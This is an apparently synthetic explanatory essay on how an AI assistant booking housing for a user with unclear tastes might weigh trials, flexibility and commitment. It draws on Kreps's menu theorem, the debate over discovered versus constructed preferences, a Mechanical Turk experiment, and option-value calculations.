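# How AI assistants should weigh flexibility against commitment for users still discovering their preferences

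## Acting for someone who does not yet know what they like

An AI assistant, here meaning a program that can use websites and other software on a person's behalf, usually starts from what that person wants, but sometimes the person does not know yet. The assistant can then keep several options open, arrange a trial of one, ask more questions, or choose one and risk being wrong. Each of these uses up money, time or patience, or risks a poor fit. Economists and psychologists worked on parts of this problem for decades before such assistants existed, and some of their advice conflicts because they disagree about what it means not to know one's own taste.

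Suppose a user is moving to a city where she has never lived and asks an assistant to arrange a year's housing. She could live in a quiet district with trees and shops that close early, or a lively one with bars, music and people in the street at midnight, but she cannot say which will suit her. She grew up in a small town and has only experienced city nights on holiday, which is poor evidence of how she would feel about them on an ordinary weeknight. The assistant could find her a year's lease in the quiet district, guessing that most people sleep better there. It could book a furnished room for the first weeks and look again once she has walked around. Or it could keep asking what she prefers, although she has already said she does not know.

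A preference is a ranking of options, all things considered, so a user who prefers the quiet flat ranks it above the lively one. Utility is a number assigned to each option, higher for the options a person ranks higher; it need not measure pleasure. A menu is a set of options from which someone will choose one later. While the user lives in the furnished room, both districts are on her menu. A commitment is a choice that removes later options or makes them harder or more expensive to take, as a year's lease does. The reversibility of a choice is how far one can undo it, and how much money or effort that takes. A lease with a break clause is more reversible than one without, though a user who leaves early still doesn't get back what she spent on the moving van. A trial is a limited and reversible use of an option, made partly to learn how well it suits the user. The furnished room can also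 serve as a trial if it is in one of the two districts.

### What assistants can arrange, and when they must ask

Commercial assistants already do this kind of work. According to Google's help page *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, current in August 2026, Gemini can find and book travel accommodation, reserve restaurant tables, schedule appointments and fill shopping carts. It is meant to ask for confirmation before it starts a task, sends a message, submits a form or schedules an event. It may hand control back to the user to pay, accept terms of service or open accounts. Google holds the user responsible for what the assistant does, including unexpected purchases.

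ChatGPT can use a browser on a remote computer. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, it can keep working after the user leaves, and it pauses when it needs input, a sign-in or confirmation. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* reports that ChatGPT also checks with the user by default before using a website, and that consequential actions need a separate confirmation. Anthropic is stricter about money. Under its *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, the user can approve a plan and let Claude work independently within it, but Claude cannot make purchases or create accounts. In a looser mode, "Automatically approve", Claude reviews its own actions for safety instead of asking about every step.

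For the flat, an assistant could draw up a shortlist, then write to landlords and book viewings with the user's agreement, and she would normally sign and pay herself. These rules protect her money, data and accounts. They apply whether or not she knows what she likes, so she can confirm a viewing, a deposit and a lease and still have no idea whether she will like the street. Much of the choosing also happens before she confirms anything. If the assistant takes her hesitation to mean that she wants quiet, and searches only quiet areas, it has decided the main question before she sees the shortlist. This is premature commitment, which means settling on one interpretation of what the user wants before gathering useful evidence.

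### Four reasons for a change of mind

Suppose the user takes the quiet flat in autumn, and in spring asks the assistant to find her something in the lively district. One possible explanation is preference discovery, which means finding out, usually by experience, about a taste one already has. *Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2019) gives the example of one of the three economists, who had never eaten celeriac and believed she would dislike it, but liked it when she tried it. On this account, she already had the taste for celeriac, and only her belief about it was wrong.

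In preference construction, by contrast, a person forms a taste they did not have before, in the course of choosing or being asked. A couple who have never had an opinion about kitchen tiles go to buy some. The salesman asks whether they want warm or cool tiles, one of them says "warm", and they leave the shop liking warm tiles. If he had asked about matt and gloss instead, they might have chosen different tiles and been just as sure of their choice.

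Tastes can also change. Someone who wants a party every weekend at twenty may want dinner with two old friends at sixty, and may have been right about herself both times. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects research on such shifts across the life span, and on how hunger and arousal change what people want within the hour.

Another case is temptation, a foreseen later desire that the person does not now want to act on. Someone who asks her flatmate to hide the biscuits knows that she will want them at eleven at night. In an email exchange that appears in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (Sugden, 2024), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman similarly wrote that many people feel their "true self" eats fewer sweets than they really do.

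All four histories produce the same record, quiet in autumn and lively in spring. They call for different help.

| Reason | What happened to the user | What would serve her now |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | She liked street life all along, and a silent winter made her notice | Move her, and trust the new choice more than the old one |
| Construction | She had no view until a colleague asked her why she lived so far from everything | Put the question to her in other words before anyone hires a van |
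| Change | Noise really would have bothered her in autumn, and it no longer does | Move her, but remember that her taste may shift again |
| Temptation | She chose quiet in order to study, and foresaw that she would want to go out | Remind her of the reason she gave in autumn, then ask |

The reversal may reflect something the user learned about their circumstances rather than their tastes. Perhaps the council has begun to dig up the quiet street. Delaney and colleagues distinguish these two kinds of learning and credit the distinction to Braga and Starmer (2005), in *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis*. An assistant that confuses the two will draw the wrong lesson when choosing the next flat.

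More evidence can help narrow down the explanations. If the user warned the assistant in autumn that she would be tempted to move, temptation is the likely explanation. If her answer changes with the wording of the question, she is probably constructing her preference as she answers. Discovery and change are harder to tell apart, because both end in a steady new preference. They differ only in whether she would have been happier in the lively district from the first week, and nobody observed how she would have felt there then.

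If the user never asks for a change, the assistant should not assume that she has found what she likes. Delaney and colleagues point out that a person who stops trying new things stops learning, and her choices then look stable whether or not they suit her. People also tend to think better of an option once they have chosen it. Kanwal and Tran report that this effect is most common where the initial preference was weak or uncertain, as it is for this user.

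### Found or made

Whether people discover their tastes or construct them is an old dispute. In *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes*, Plott (1996) proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that each person has coherent preferences but that her choices do not necessarily reveal them. Various biases can sway her in an unfamiliar task, but with sufficient incentives and experience she makes what Plott calls "considered choices", which reflect her stable underlying preferences. People come to understand what they want "through a process of reflection and practice", as Plott puts it (quoted in Tufano, 2008, *Are 'True' Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?*). Under this hypothesis, choices that break the usual rules of rationality are mistakes and should become rarer with practice.

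The psychologist Paul Slovic took nearly the opposite view. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, reviews experiments in which people reverse their rankings when the experimenter changes only the form of the question. Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic ran one of these on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. Players met two bets:

- The safer bet gave eleven chances in twelve of winning 12 chips and one chance of losing 24.
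- The riskier bet gave two chances in twelve of winning 79 chips and ten chances of losing 5.

Players chose a safer bet and a riskier one about equally often when each paid nine chips on average. But when the experimenters asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one. Slovic's explanation is that people pay more attention to the amounts of money when they set a price and to the odds when they choose.

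The same thing happens without gambling. When respondents were asked to choose between two road-safety programmes, 67% took the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the two equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied that they would choose the programme that saved more lives. The user might do something similar with her flats. She might pick the quiet one when the assistant asks her to choose, because quiet is easy to justify, but name a higher rent for the lively one when it asks what each is worth to her.

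If the ranking depends on the question, it is hard to say which ranking a person held before being asked. Slovic concluded that people construct their preferences on the spot when a choice is important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as the choice of a job, a surgical treatment or a home. A later collection, *The Construction of Preference* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 2006), extends the idea to law, marketing and economics.

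In 1979 Plott and David Grether ran a careful experiment to discredit the reversals, and were surprised when the reversals persisted. Other economists later eliminated them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, roughly as the discovered preference hypothesis predicts. But Sugden recalls that when he and his colleagues tested the hypothesis around 2000, violations of standard theory often continued even after repeated, paid experience.

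People's choices can settle down without their having discovered a preference. Tufano tested whether people were discovering their preferences or being influenced by prices. Two hundred students sampled an unpleasant mixture of vinegar and a soft drink, then said how much they would need to be paid to drink more. They did this over six rounds in thirty-two small markets, learning their own market's price after each round. If they were discovering how much they disliked the drink, average bids should have stayed similar across markets, because students were assigned to markets at random. If the price was shaping their valuations, each market should have drifted towards its own level. In the first round, differences between markets accounted for 17% of the variation in bids, about what chance would produce. By the sixth, they accounted for 57%, as bids became more alike within each market and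 less alike between markets.

A person learns more from a winter in a flat than from a price on a blackboard, so this result does not settle the matter for housing. *The Synthesis of Preference* takes an intermediate position, accepting that people construct many preferences but arguing that enthusiasm for this idea has gone too far and that inherent dispositions are everywhere. That seems the most plausible description of the user. She can discover that street noise wakes her at three, but she may have no view on whether an unbroken night is worth a long ride home from her friends until she has to form one.

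Kahneman rejected Plott's hypothesis but still thought that people often know which of their conflicting answers represents them better, typically the one they gave when calm and with time to reflect. He added that in some cases they are "dumbfounded" and have no answer. An assistant could therefore ask a user which of her answers she trusts. Sugden doubts that people's judgements on that point are steady enough to rely on heavily. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2015) criticises the habit of imagining a rational agent inside each person, whose true wishes are distorted by a psychological shell. The criticism applies to any assistant that would overrule a user in the name of what she "really" wants.

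An assistant that followed Plott would assume that the user already has tastes it does not yet know. It would try to help her gain experience, give her later choices more weight than her early ones, and treat inconsistencies in her answers as noise. It would also have to acknowledge that housing gives people few chances to learn what they like, since most rent only a handful of flats and sign their first lease without any practice.

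On Slovic's view, asking people what they prefer helps produce the answer, so there is less to uncover. He quotes a proposal that survey designers should work as architects of values rather than archaeologists. An assistant taking this approach would present the trade-off to the user in more than one form, show her where her answers conflict, and help her reach a decision whose reasons she can stand by. Slovic also cites the philosopher Douglas MacLean's warning that doctors help construct their patients' preferences and should do so consciously and without domination. *DISCOVERLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) identifies the same risk with language models, which have more influence over a user's intentions when she starts with no direction and constructs them in the conversation.

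The two views also imply different advice about trials. If the user is discovering a taste, it should matter little which district she tries first, as long as she gives both a fair chance. If she is constructing one, her first month may set the standard for judging the second, much as early prices did in Tufano's markets, and the assistant has already biased the result by booking the furnished room in one district.

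## Preference for flexibility: Kreps's axioms

The user in her furnished room would probably pay something to keep both districts open, long before she knows which she will choose. Her willingness to pay is already evidence about her tastes. If she were certain of ending up in the quiet district, she would pay nothing to keep the lively one available. The economist David Kreps built a theory on this observation in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979), which considers someone who ranks menus of options now and will pick one option from her menu later. Kreps infers the tastes she might turn out to have from how she ranks the menus, rather than assuming a list of them at the start.

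### When a menu is worth its best item

In the standard model of choice, a person knows what she will want, so a menu is worth exactly as much as the best item on it. If the user gives the quiet flat a utility of 5 and the lively flat 3, a menu with both is worth 5, the same as the quiet flat alone. Hamze Bajgiran and Echenique (2022), in *A Mathematical Theory of Classifiers*, give the example of a shopper who has settled on one model of camera and so finds every shop that stocks it equally good. If such a person merges two menus, the result is worth exactly as much to her as the better of the two.

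People often want to keep their options open. Someone booking a table for next month may prefer a restaurant that serves both steak and chicken to one that serves only steak, and to one that serves only chicken. The standard model doesn't allow both preferences, because one of the single-dish restaurants already serves her favourite.

### Two axioms and a theorem

Kreps assumes a finite number of items and a person who can compare any two menus without going round in circles. He then replaces the standard model with two weaker conditions:

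- Monotonicity: a menu is at least as good as any smaller menu contained in it.
- Worthless additions stay worthless: if adding x′ to menu x does not improve x, then adding x′ to any larger menu that contains x does not improve that menu either.

Monotonicity is the preference for flexibility. A person who can ignore the items she doesn't want loses nothing by having them on the menu. The condition fails for anyone who would be better off with a smaller menu, such as the woman who asked her flatmate to hide the biscuits.

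Under the worthless-addition axiom, options that add nothing to a menu also add nothing to any larger menu that contains it. Suppose the user's menu holds only the quiet flat, and the assistant offers to add a damp basement on the same street. She is indifferent, because she can't imagine a mood in which she would take the basement over the quiet flat. If the menu also held the lively flat, the basement should still add nothing, because she could still choose the quiet flat and would prefer it to the basement in every mood she can imagine. In symbols, with ~ for indifference and ∪ for merging menus, if x ~ x ∪ x′, then x ∪ x″ ~ x ∪ x′ ∪ x″ for every x″. The axiom excludes a person who wants the basement on her menu only when some third flat is also there. Since she will live in just one of them, it is hard to see how the third flat could make the basement more useful.

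Kreps's theorem is that a person's ranking of menus satisfies these conditions exactly when she ranks them as if by the formula

V(x) = Σₛ max U(z, s)

Here s runs over a finite set of subjective states, which are the tastes a person might turn out to have, inferred from how she ranks menus. U(z, s) is the utility of item z under taste s, and the maximum is over the items on menu x. The value of a menu is therefore the sum, across all tastes, of the utility of the item she would pick under each one.

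Kreps's steak and chicken example illustrates the sum if we assume the diner has two possible moods. In the steak mood, steak contributes 0.9 and chicken contributes nothing. In the chicken mood, chicken contributes 0.1 and steak contributes nothing.

| Menu | Steak mood | Chicken mood | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steak only | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Chicken only | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Steak and chicken | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |

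In the standard model, the last menu would be worth 0.9. The extra 0.1 comes entirely from being able to order chicken if the chicken mood occurs.

The theorem gives an assistant a way to question a wish for flexibility. When the user says she wants to keep the lively district open, the assistant can ask under what circumstances she would move there. If she can describe some, the assistant has learned about a taste she thinks she may have. If she can't, either she is wrong about how much the option is worth to her, or she wants it open for some reason other than moving there.

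### From the ranking to the tastes

The proof depends on a relation that Kreps calls domination. A menu x dominates a menu x′ when adding the options in x′ to x makes it no more valuable, or x ~ x ∪ x′. The quiet flat dominates the basement but not the lively flat, because even if the user prefers the quiet flat, she would still like to have the lively one as an option.

If x dominates both x′ and x″, it also dominates their union, because adding x′ to x is worthless and, by the worthless-addition axiom, so is then adding x″. Every menu x therefore dominates a largest menu, formed by adding to x every item that x makes redundant. Hamze Bajgiran and Echenique study the step from x to this largest menu as a closure operator, a tool that is also used in topology and can describe how a machine-learning classifier groups data points. A menu is closed if it already contains everything it dominates.

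Each closed menu, except the one that contains everything, now defines a subjective state in which items on the menu are worth 0 and all other items are worth 1. For the diner, "steak only" is closed because steak does not make chicken redundant. It defines the chicken mood, in which steak is worth 0 and chicken is worth 1. "Chicken only" is also closed and defines the steak mood.

A menu scores 1 in a state if it has at least one item outside the corresponding closed menu, and 0 otherwise. If x dominates x′, any closed menu that contains all of x also contains all of x′, so x′ scores 0 in every state where x does. If x does not dominate x′, the closed menu made up of everything x dominates contains all of x but not all of x′, so x scores 0 and x′ scores 1 in the corresponding state. Therefore, one menu dominates another exactly when it scores at least as well in every state.

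That leaves pairs such as steak and chicken, where neither dominates the other but the diner still prefers one. Weighting the states accounts for these preferences. The weights are chosen in order, from the best menus to the worst. The state that comes from the closure of x lowers the scores of only the menus that x dominates, and the diner ranks none of those above x. Its weight can therefore be large enough to push x below all the better menus without lowering any of them. Because there are finitely many menus, the procedure ends, and the sum of each menu's weighted scores reproduces the whole ranking.

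### Why 0.9 is not a 90 per cent chance

The procedure allows many different weights. If the steak mood has weight 0.6 and the chicken mood 0.4, the menus offering steak, chicken and both are worth 0.6, 0.4 and 1. The diner still ranks both dishes first, steak second and chicken last. The representation is ordinal, meaning that only the order of the numbers matters. Adding the utilities is also just a convenience. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini explain in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* that Kreps also considered rules that combine the best utilities from each state in any strictly increasing way, and found that they describe exactly the same rankings as a sum does.

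The representation is also "as if", meaning that a person who satisfies the axioms behaves like someone with a list of possible tastes in mind but may have no such list. Dekel and colleagues say they are agnostic about whether she actually foresees these tastes. The representation therefore doesn't settle the old dispute over whether people discover or construct their preferences. A user who suspects she has an undiscovered liking for street life might rank menus the same way as one who expects to form a view only when she has to sign.

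Even if the numbers 0.9 and 0.1 did mean something, they would not be probabilities. A contribution of 0.9 might come from a 90 per cent chance of a mood in which steak is worth 1, or from a 50 per cent chance of a mood in which it is worth 1.8. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, gives the general argument that multiplying a state's probability by some factor and dividing its utilities by the same factor leaves the value of every menu unchanged. An assistant therefore cannot tell from the user's ranking of menus whether she thinks she will probably want the lively district, or thinks it unlikely but would be miserable without it. Either is a reason to keep the district open, but only the first is a reason to expect her to move there.

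The list of tastes is not fixed either. Dekel and colleagues show this with a person who simply prefers longer menus to shorter ones. Their example can be adapted to a user choosing among three districts, one quiet, one lively and one by the river. The table lists two sets of three tastes, A and B, that she might have.

| District | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
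| Lively | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Riverside | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Under A, any single district is worth 1, any two are worth 2 and all three are worth 3. Under B, the values are 3, 5 and 6. Both sets therefore give the same ranking, with longer menus above shorter ones, even though in A she cares about one district and is indifferent between the other two, while in B she is never indifferent. An assistant could not work out from her ranking of every possible menu whether to look for a second-best district if her favourite were full.

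### Three ways to learn more

Dekel and colleagues solve the problem of the two lists by adding lotteries to the menus. For example, a user's menu might contain the quiet flat and a coin toss between the lively and riverside flats. The assistant offers to add a coin toss between the quiet and riverside flats. Under list A, the menu is worth 2 with or without the new toss. Under list B, its value rises from 4.5 to 5, because with taste B3, which ranks riverside first and quiet second, she prefers the new toss to both existing items. The assistant can therefore rule out at least one of the lists from whether she values the addition.

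With enough questions of this kind, only one set of later tastes fits. This result requires each of those tastes to rank lotteries by their average utility. It also requires her to be indifferent to adding the option of tossing a coin between items already on her menu, which Dekel and colleagues regard as a weak requirement. Under these assumptions, the number of tastes is a meaningful measure of how uncertain she is, and if her ranking has an additive form, the adding-up is meaningful too. Dekel and colleagues can also drop monotonicity, and their model then separates the circumstances in which she wants flexibility from those in which she would rather be committed.

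The theory uses lotteries whose odds everyone knows, such as a coin toss between two flats, and few tenants have ever answered questions about those. Dekel and colleagues reasonably point out that ordinary options are already lotteries, since a person who orders a dish cares about its spices and texture but can only guess at them. A flat that the user has seen only in photographs is likewise a lottery over damp, noise and neighbours, but she has to supply the odds herself.

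Lotteries do not recover the probabilities of the tastes, so Sadowski lets the menu depend on a public event. His example is a retailer who agrees a contract with a supplier today and orders stock tomorrow. By then, only she will know whether demand is high or low. Both will know whether consumer confidence is high or low, so the contract can give her a different choice of quantities for each level of confidence.

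Suppose high and low confidence are equally likely. The retailer is indifferent between raising the probability of a large delivery by one percentage point when confidence is high and raising it by three points when confidence is low. She wants the large delivery only if demand is high, so she must think high demand is three times as likely under high confidence as under low. A similar question about small deliveries shows that she thinks low demand is half as likely under high confidence as under low. The only beliefs that fit both answers are a 60 per cent chance of high demand when confidence is high and a 20 per cent chance when it is low.

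The method needs public events that shift the user's beliefs about her tastes in enough different ways. In the simplest form of Sadowski's condition, there must be at least as many independent sets of beliefs as there are relevant tastes. The events must also not change the utilities. In the flat example, a week in a noisy hotel might work, because how well she sleeps there is evidence of her taste and doesn't change either district. A new night bus would be a poor choice, because it would improve the quiet district as well as change her mind about it.

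Watching what a person later picks seems the most useful approach for an assistant, and Ahn and Sarver (2013) take it in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*. They treat her later choice as random because an observer cannot see which taste she has when she makes it. Two axioms connect this choice to her earlier preference over menus. If she strictly prefers to have an item added to her menu, she must sometimes choose it. Conversely, if she sometimes chooses an item, she must have strictly preferred to have it added. The converse does not apply to ties, because a person who finds two items equally good may choose between them at random and would not miss either one if the other remained. Ahn and Sarver exclude ties by checking that she would still sometimes choose the item after small changes to it and to the rest of the menu.

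When both axioms hold, exactly one set of tastes, probabilities and utilities explains both what she keeps open and what she picks. The frequencies of her choices give the probabilities, and her ranking of menus then gives the utilities. In the diner example, suppose that questions about lotteries have fixed the contributions of steak and chicken at 0.9 and 0.1. If she orders steak nine times in ten, each dish is worth 1 to her when she is in the mood for it. If she orders it five times in ten, steak is worth 1.8 when she is in the mood for it and chicken only 0.2, so even when she is in the mood for chicken, she would hardly mind if it ran out.

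The approach can also expose tastes that a person has overlooked. Suppose an assistant plans a user's Saturday evenings. She would not pay anything to have a late bar on the list of suggestions, but when the assistant leaves one on, she goes there three Saturdays in ten. In Ahn and Sarver's terms, she satisfies the axiom that she sometimes uses what she would pay for, but violates the converse, that she would pay for whatever she sometimes uses. They prove that such a person acts as if she foresaw some of her tastes perfectly and did not foresee the others at all. Her choices show how often an overlooked taste occurs, but not how much it matters to her, because she never ranked a menu with that taste in mind.

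In the opposite pattern, a user insists on having a gallery on the list every week but never goes. Ahn and Sarver suggest that she may value freedom of choice for its own sake. She may also be wrong about herself, and the assistant should not take the gallery off the list without asking her which it is.

All this requires a person to choose repeatedly from the same menu while her expectations stay the same. Ahn and Sarver acknowledge that this is difficult, because someone who discovers an overlooked taste will take it into account the next time she ranks menus, and she discovers some tastes only after living with an option. An assistant can observe a user's choice for Saturday evening every week, but a year's lease gives it only one observation, and by the time it gets a second, the user knows the city.

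### What workers paid for a choice of targets

Dean and McNeill (2014), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, tested these ideas by asking workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay, to add pairs of three-digit numbers. The Low contract paid 20 cents for 20 correct sums, and the High contract paid 40 cents for 50. In menu terms, the Flex contract was the union of the two, so workers could decide during the session which target to aim for.

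Each worker first did a session under each contract, in random order. They then chose between pairs of contracts, with small side payments attached to one contract or the other, and Dean and McNeill implemented one of those choices in a final session. A worker had a strict preference for flexibility if they gave up at least a cent to have Flex instead of Low and at least a cent to have Flex instead of High.

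Of 239 workers, 124 passed an attention check. Among these, 35% strictly preferred flexibility, about twice the 17% expected from random rankings. Only 6% paid for a smaller menu, 32% behaved as the standard model predicts, 19% were indifferent throughout, and the other 9% made cyclic choices. When Dean and McNeill also varied the low target, offering 20 cents for 15, 10 or 5 sums, 48% strictly preferred flexibility for at least one target. Their abstract reports the 48%, but each worker had four chances to qualify, so 35% is the better estimate for any one decision.

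The link between paying for an option and using it was well supported. Among workers who paid to have the low target added to High, 37% had stopped at that target in their Flex session, compared with 9% of those who did not pay. For the high target, the figures were 77% and 42%. Ahn and Sarver's converse axiom was nearly as well supported. Of the workers who had used the low target under Flex, 83% paid to have it. Excluding workers who were indifferent between all the contracts, the share was 96%.

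These figures support the theory less strongly than they seem to. Each worker did only one session under Flex, so Dean and McNeill had to pool workers with similar rankings to estimate how often people chose each target. Pooled data cannot show that any one worker's choices varied. The Flex session also came before the workers ranked the contracts. Someone who had just stopped at 20 sums may have paid for that target because she remembered using it, whereas the theory is about what people expect to do next.

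Dean and McNeill found little sign that workers wanted Flex because they feared running out of time. Among workers whose pace in at least one session was too slow to complete 50 sums, 17% showed a preference for flexibility, compared with 39% of the rest.

In a separate treatment, Dean and McNeill introduced uncertainty about the job. The high target was equally likely to be 30 or 70 sums, and workers learned which only after choosing a contract. Of the 61 attentive workers, 41% strictly preferred flexibility, compared with 23% when they knew the target would be 30 and 16% when they knew it would be 70. This shows that uncertainty can make people pay for larger menus. But even a worker with stable tastes would want flexibility here if she was willing to do 30 sums for 40 cents but not 70 sums, so the treatment doesn't show how much of the original 35% came from uncertainty about tastes.

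The stakes were tiny. Workers earned $1.35 on average and valued the addition of the 20-sum target at about 4 cents. They also chose their contract shortly before working under it. The user has far more to be uncertain about because she is choosing housing for a year in a city she doesn't know, but the experiment doesn't show how much more she would pay for flexibility.

### When the menu itself is news

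Dean and McNeill's workers had tried every contract, so an extra target in a contract taught them nothing about the other target. Extra items on a restaurant menu can teach a customer something about the other dishes, as Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa pointed out in 1957. Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, retell their example. A customer finds steak and fish on the menu and orders fish. The waiter then tells him that frog's legs and fried snails are also available, and the customer orders steak instead. He thinks only good restaurants serve frog's legs and snails, and he trusts only a good restaurant to cook steak.

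If he ranks menus by the same reasoning, he breaks the worthless-addition axiom. Adding steak to a menu of fish is worthless to him, because he would never order steak in an unknown kitchen, but adding it to a menu of fish, frog's legs and snails is worth something, because he would order it there. No list of subjective states can produce this ranking. Yet he always preferred good steak to fish and fish to bad steak, and he was never unsure of those tastes. He lacked information about the cook.

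Monotonicity can fail for a similar reason. In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, which Bhattacharyya and colleagues also discuss, a man invites a woman he has just met for coffee, and she accepts. He then adds that they could smoke marijuana instead, and she goes home. She learned something about him from the extra option, and that made the coffee less attractive.

One repair is to describe the items more fully. "Steak from a good kitchen" and "steak from a doubtful kitchen" are different dishes, and a customer who ranks them separately is consistent again. *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) instead gives the customer two rankings, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without, though in its version he switches from chicken to steak. Both repairs require knowing what the frog's legs mean to him, which a record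 of his choices does not contain.

Kalai and colleagues show how far a record of choices alone can mislead. Some people always order the second-cheapest wine, perhaps because they suspect the cheapest is undrinkable. An observer who saw only their choices from every possible list of 16 wines would need at least four fixed rankings to explain them, and none of those rankings would be related to the real reason.

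An assistant's shortlist can carry information, like the restaurant's menu, because the user knows the flats on it were selected. Suppose she has twice ignored a cheap flat on a lively street, and the assistant then adds an expensive flat on the same street. She may conclude that people pay a premium to live there, and ask to see the cheap one. An assistant that applied Kreps's theory mechanically would record a new taste for nightlife, although she has only revised her opinion of the street. The assistant has also influenced that opinion unintentionally, and the new opinion may be unfounded if the expensive flat was listed only because it was the last one left in her size.

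The assistant can reduce the problem by telling the user why each flat is on the list. If she knows that the expensive flat was included for its size, she has no reason to treat it as a recommendation of the street. The assistant can also ask what changed her mind about the cheap flat before it looks for more like it.

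## Option value: when waiting is worth its price

Kreps's theory can show that the user wants to keep both districts open, but not how much rent the assistant should spend to do so. Economists answer that question with option value, the expected gain from choosing after learning more rather than now. They developed it for decisions that are hard to undo, such as clearing a forest or building a factory, and the same calculation works for a year's lease.

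### A forest and a factory

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked when to develop wild land if its value is still uncertain and development can't be undone. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives a simplified version in which a government can leave a forest standing for now and decide later whether to clear it for farming. Preserving it throughout is worth 320 if the forest turns out to hold valuable genetic information and 60 if it does not. Leaving it for now and clearing it later is worth 140 in either case. If the government learns whether the forest holds this information before it decides, it will preserve the forest if it does and clear it if it does not. At even odds, that plan is worth 230 on average. If the government had to commit today to preserving or clearing it later,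 its best choice would be to preserve it, for an average of 190. The option value is the difference, 40.

In general, if A and B are the values of two later choices and E is the average over everything one might learn,

option value = E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B])

The option value of waiting is the expected value of the best choice after learning minus the value of the best choice now. It is never negative, because a person who learns more can still do what she would have done without learning. It also doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, as Fisher (1997) points out in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. Arrow and Fisher called it "quasi-option value" to distinguish it from an older "option value" that does depend on attitudes to risk and can be negative. Many economists have since dropped the "quasi".

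Also in 1974, Claude Henry described the irreversibility effect, the principle that someone who expects to learn more before making later choices should take a more reversible position today. *Experimental evidence on the irreversibility effect* reports that laboratory participants respond this way when choosing between more and less flexible portfolios.

If the drawbacks of waiting outweigh the option value, it is better to go ahead at once, even with something irreversible. A positive option value is therefore not enough to justify waiting. The economist Myrick Freeman had argued that the value could be negative, but Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, trace his mistake to confusing the option value with the net benefit of preserving the land.

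Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business investment. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck 1990) gives the example of a firm that can spend $800 on a factory that will make one widget a year for ever. A widget sells for $100 this year. From next year the price will be either $150 or $50 for good, with equal chances, and the interest rate is 10 per cent. Building now has an expected profit of $300, so the usual business-school rule is to build. But if the firm waits a year and builds only if the price rises, its expected profit in today's money is $386. The option to wait is therefore worth $86. Waiting would be worse if the factory cost less than $642, because the firm would lose more from a year without sales than it would gain by avoiding a bad investment.

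Fisher argued that this is the same quantity as Arrow and Fisher's. *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent* disputes his proof and splits the investment version into the value of new information and the value of postponement itself. In the factory example, a firm that resolved today to build next year, whatever the price, would expect about $273. Learning the price first raises that to $386, a gain of about $114. Postponement alone loses about $27, and the two together give the $86, allowing for rounding. Postponement can also be a gain. If rents in the user's new city always fall once the students have settled in, she has a reason to wait even if she learns nothing in the meantime.

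### What the user should pay to find out

Suppose the user will stay for 12 months and exactly one of the two districts suits her. A month is worth 10 in the district that suits her and 4 in the other. The chance that she prefers the quiet district is 0.6, so a month there is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6 on average. She could also take neutral lodging outside both districts, worth 6 a month, or try the quiet district for a month at an extra cost of 3.

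| Plan | Opening period | Remaining months | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to quiet now | – | 12 × 7.6 | 91.2 |
| Two months in neutral lodging, taste becomes clear | 2 × 6 | 10 × 10 | 112 |
| Two months in neutral lodging, taste stays unclear | 2 × 6 | 10 × 7.6 | 88 |
| One-month trial of quiet, taste becomes clear | 7.6 − 3 | 11 × 10 | 114.6 |

The option value of the neutral lodging is 100 − 76 = 24, the amount she gains over the last ten months if she knows her taste. She loses 3.2 by waiting two months, since each month there is worth 1.6 less than a month in the quiet district. If she learns nothing, she still loses the 3.2 and faces the same gamble as before.

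These totals already include the benefit of flexibility, so an assistant that compares them should not add a bonus to the flexible plans for keeping options open. The OECD chapter warns against the same error in cost-benefit analysis, where some analysts list option value as if it were a separate benefit of a forest, like its timber.

To get a general rule for trials, let T be the length of the stay in months, p the chance that she prefers quiet, and c the extra cost of a one-month trial. She spends the first month in the quiet district whether she commits or tries it, so that month cancels out apart from c. In every later month, the trial gives her 10 and commitment gives her 10p + 4(1 − p) on average. The difference is 6(1 − p), so a trial beats committing when

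(T − 1) · 6 · (1 − p) > c

The left side multiplies the months left after the trial by what she loses each month in the wrong district and by the chance that quiet is wrong for her. For a 12-month stay and a trial cost of 3, the trial is better unless p, the assistant's confidence that she prefers quiet, is above about 0.955.

For a two-month stay, committing at once is better because a trial would leave only one month to use what she learned. The trial would be better only if p were below 0.5, and quiet would then no longer be the better guess. At p = 0.6, committing gives 15.2 and the trial gives 14.6. For a three-month stay at the same p, the trial is better, by 24.6 to 22.8.

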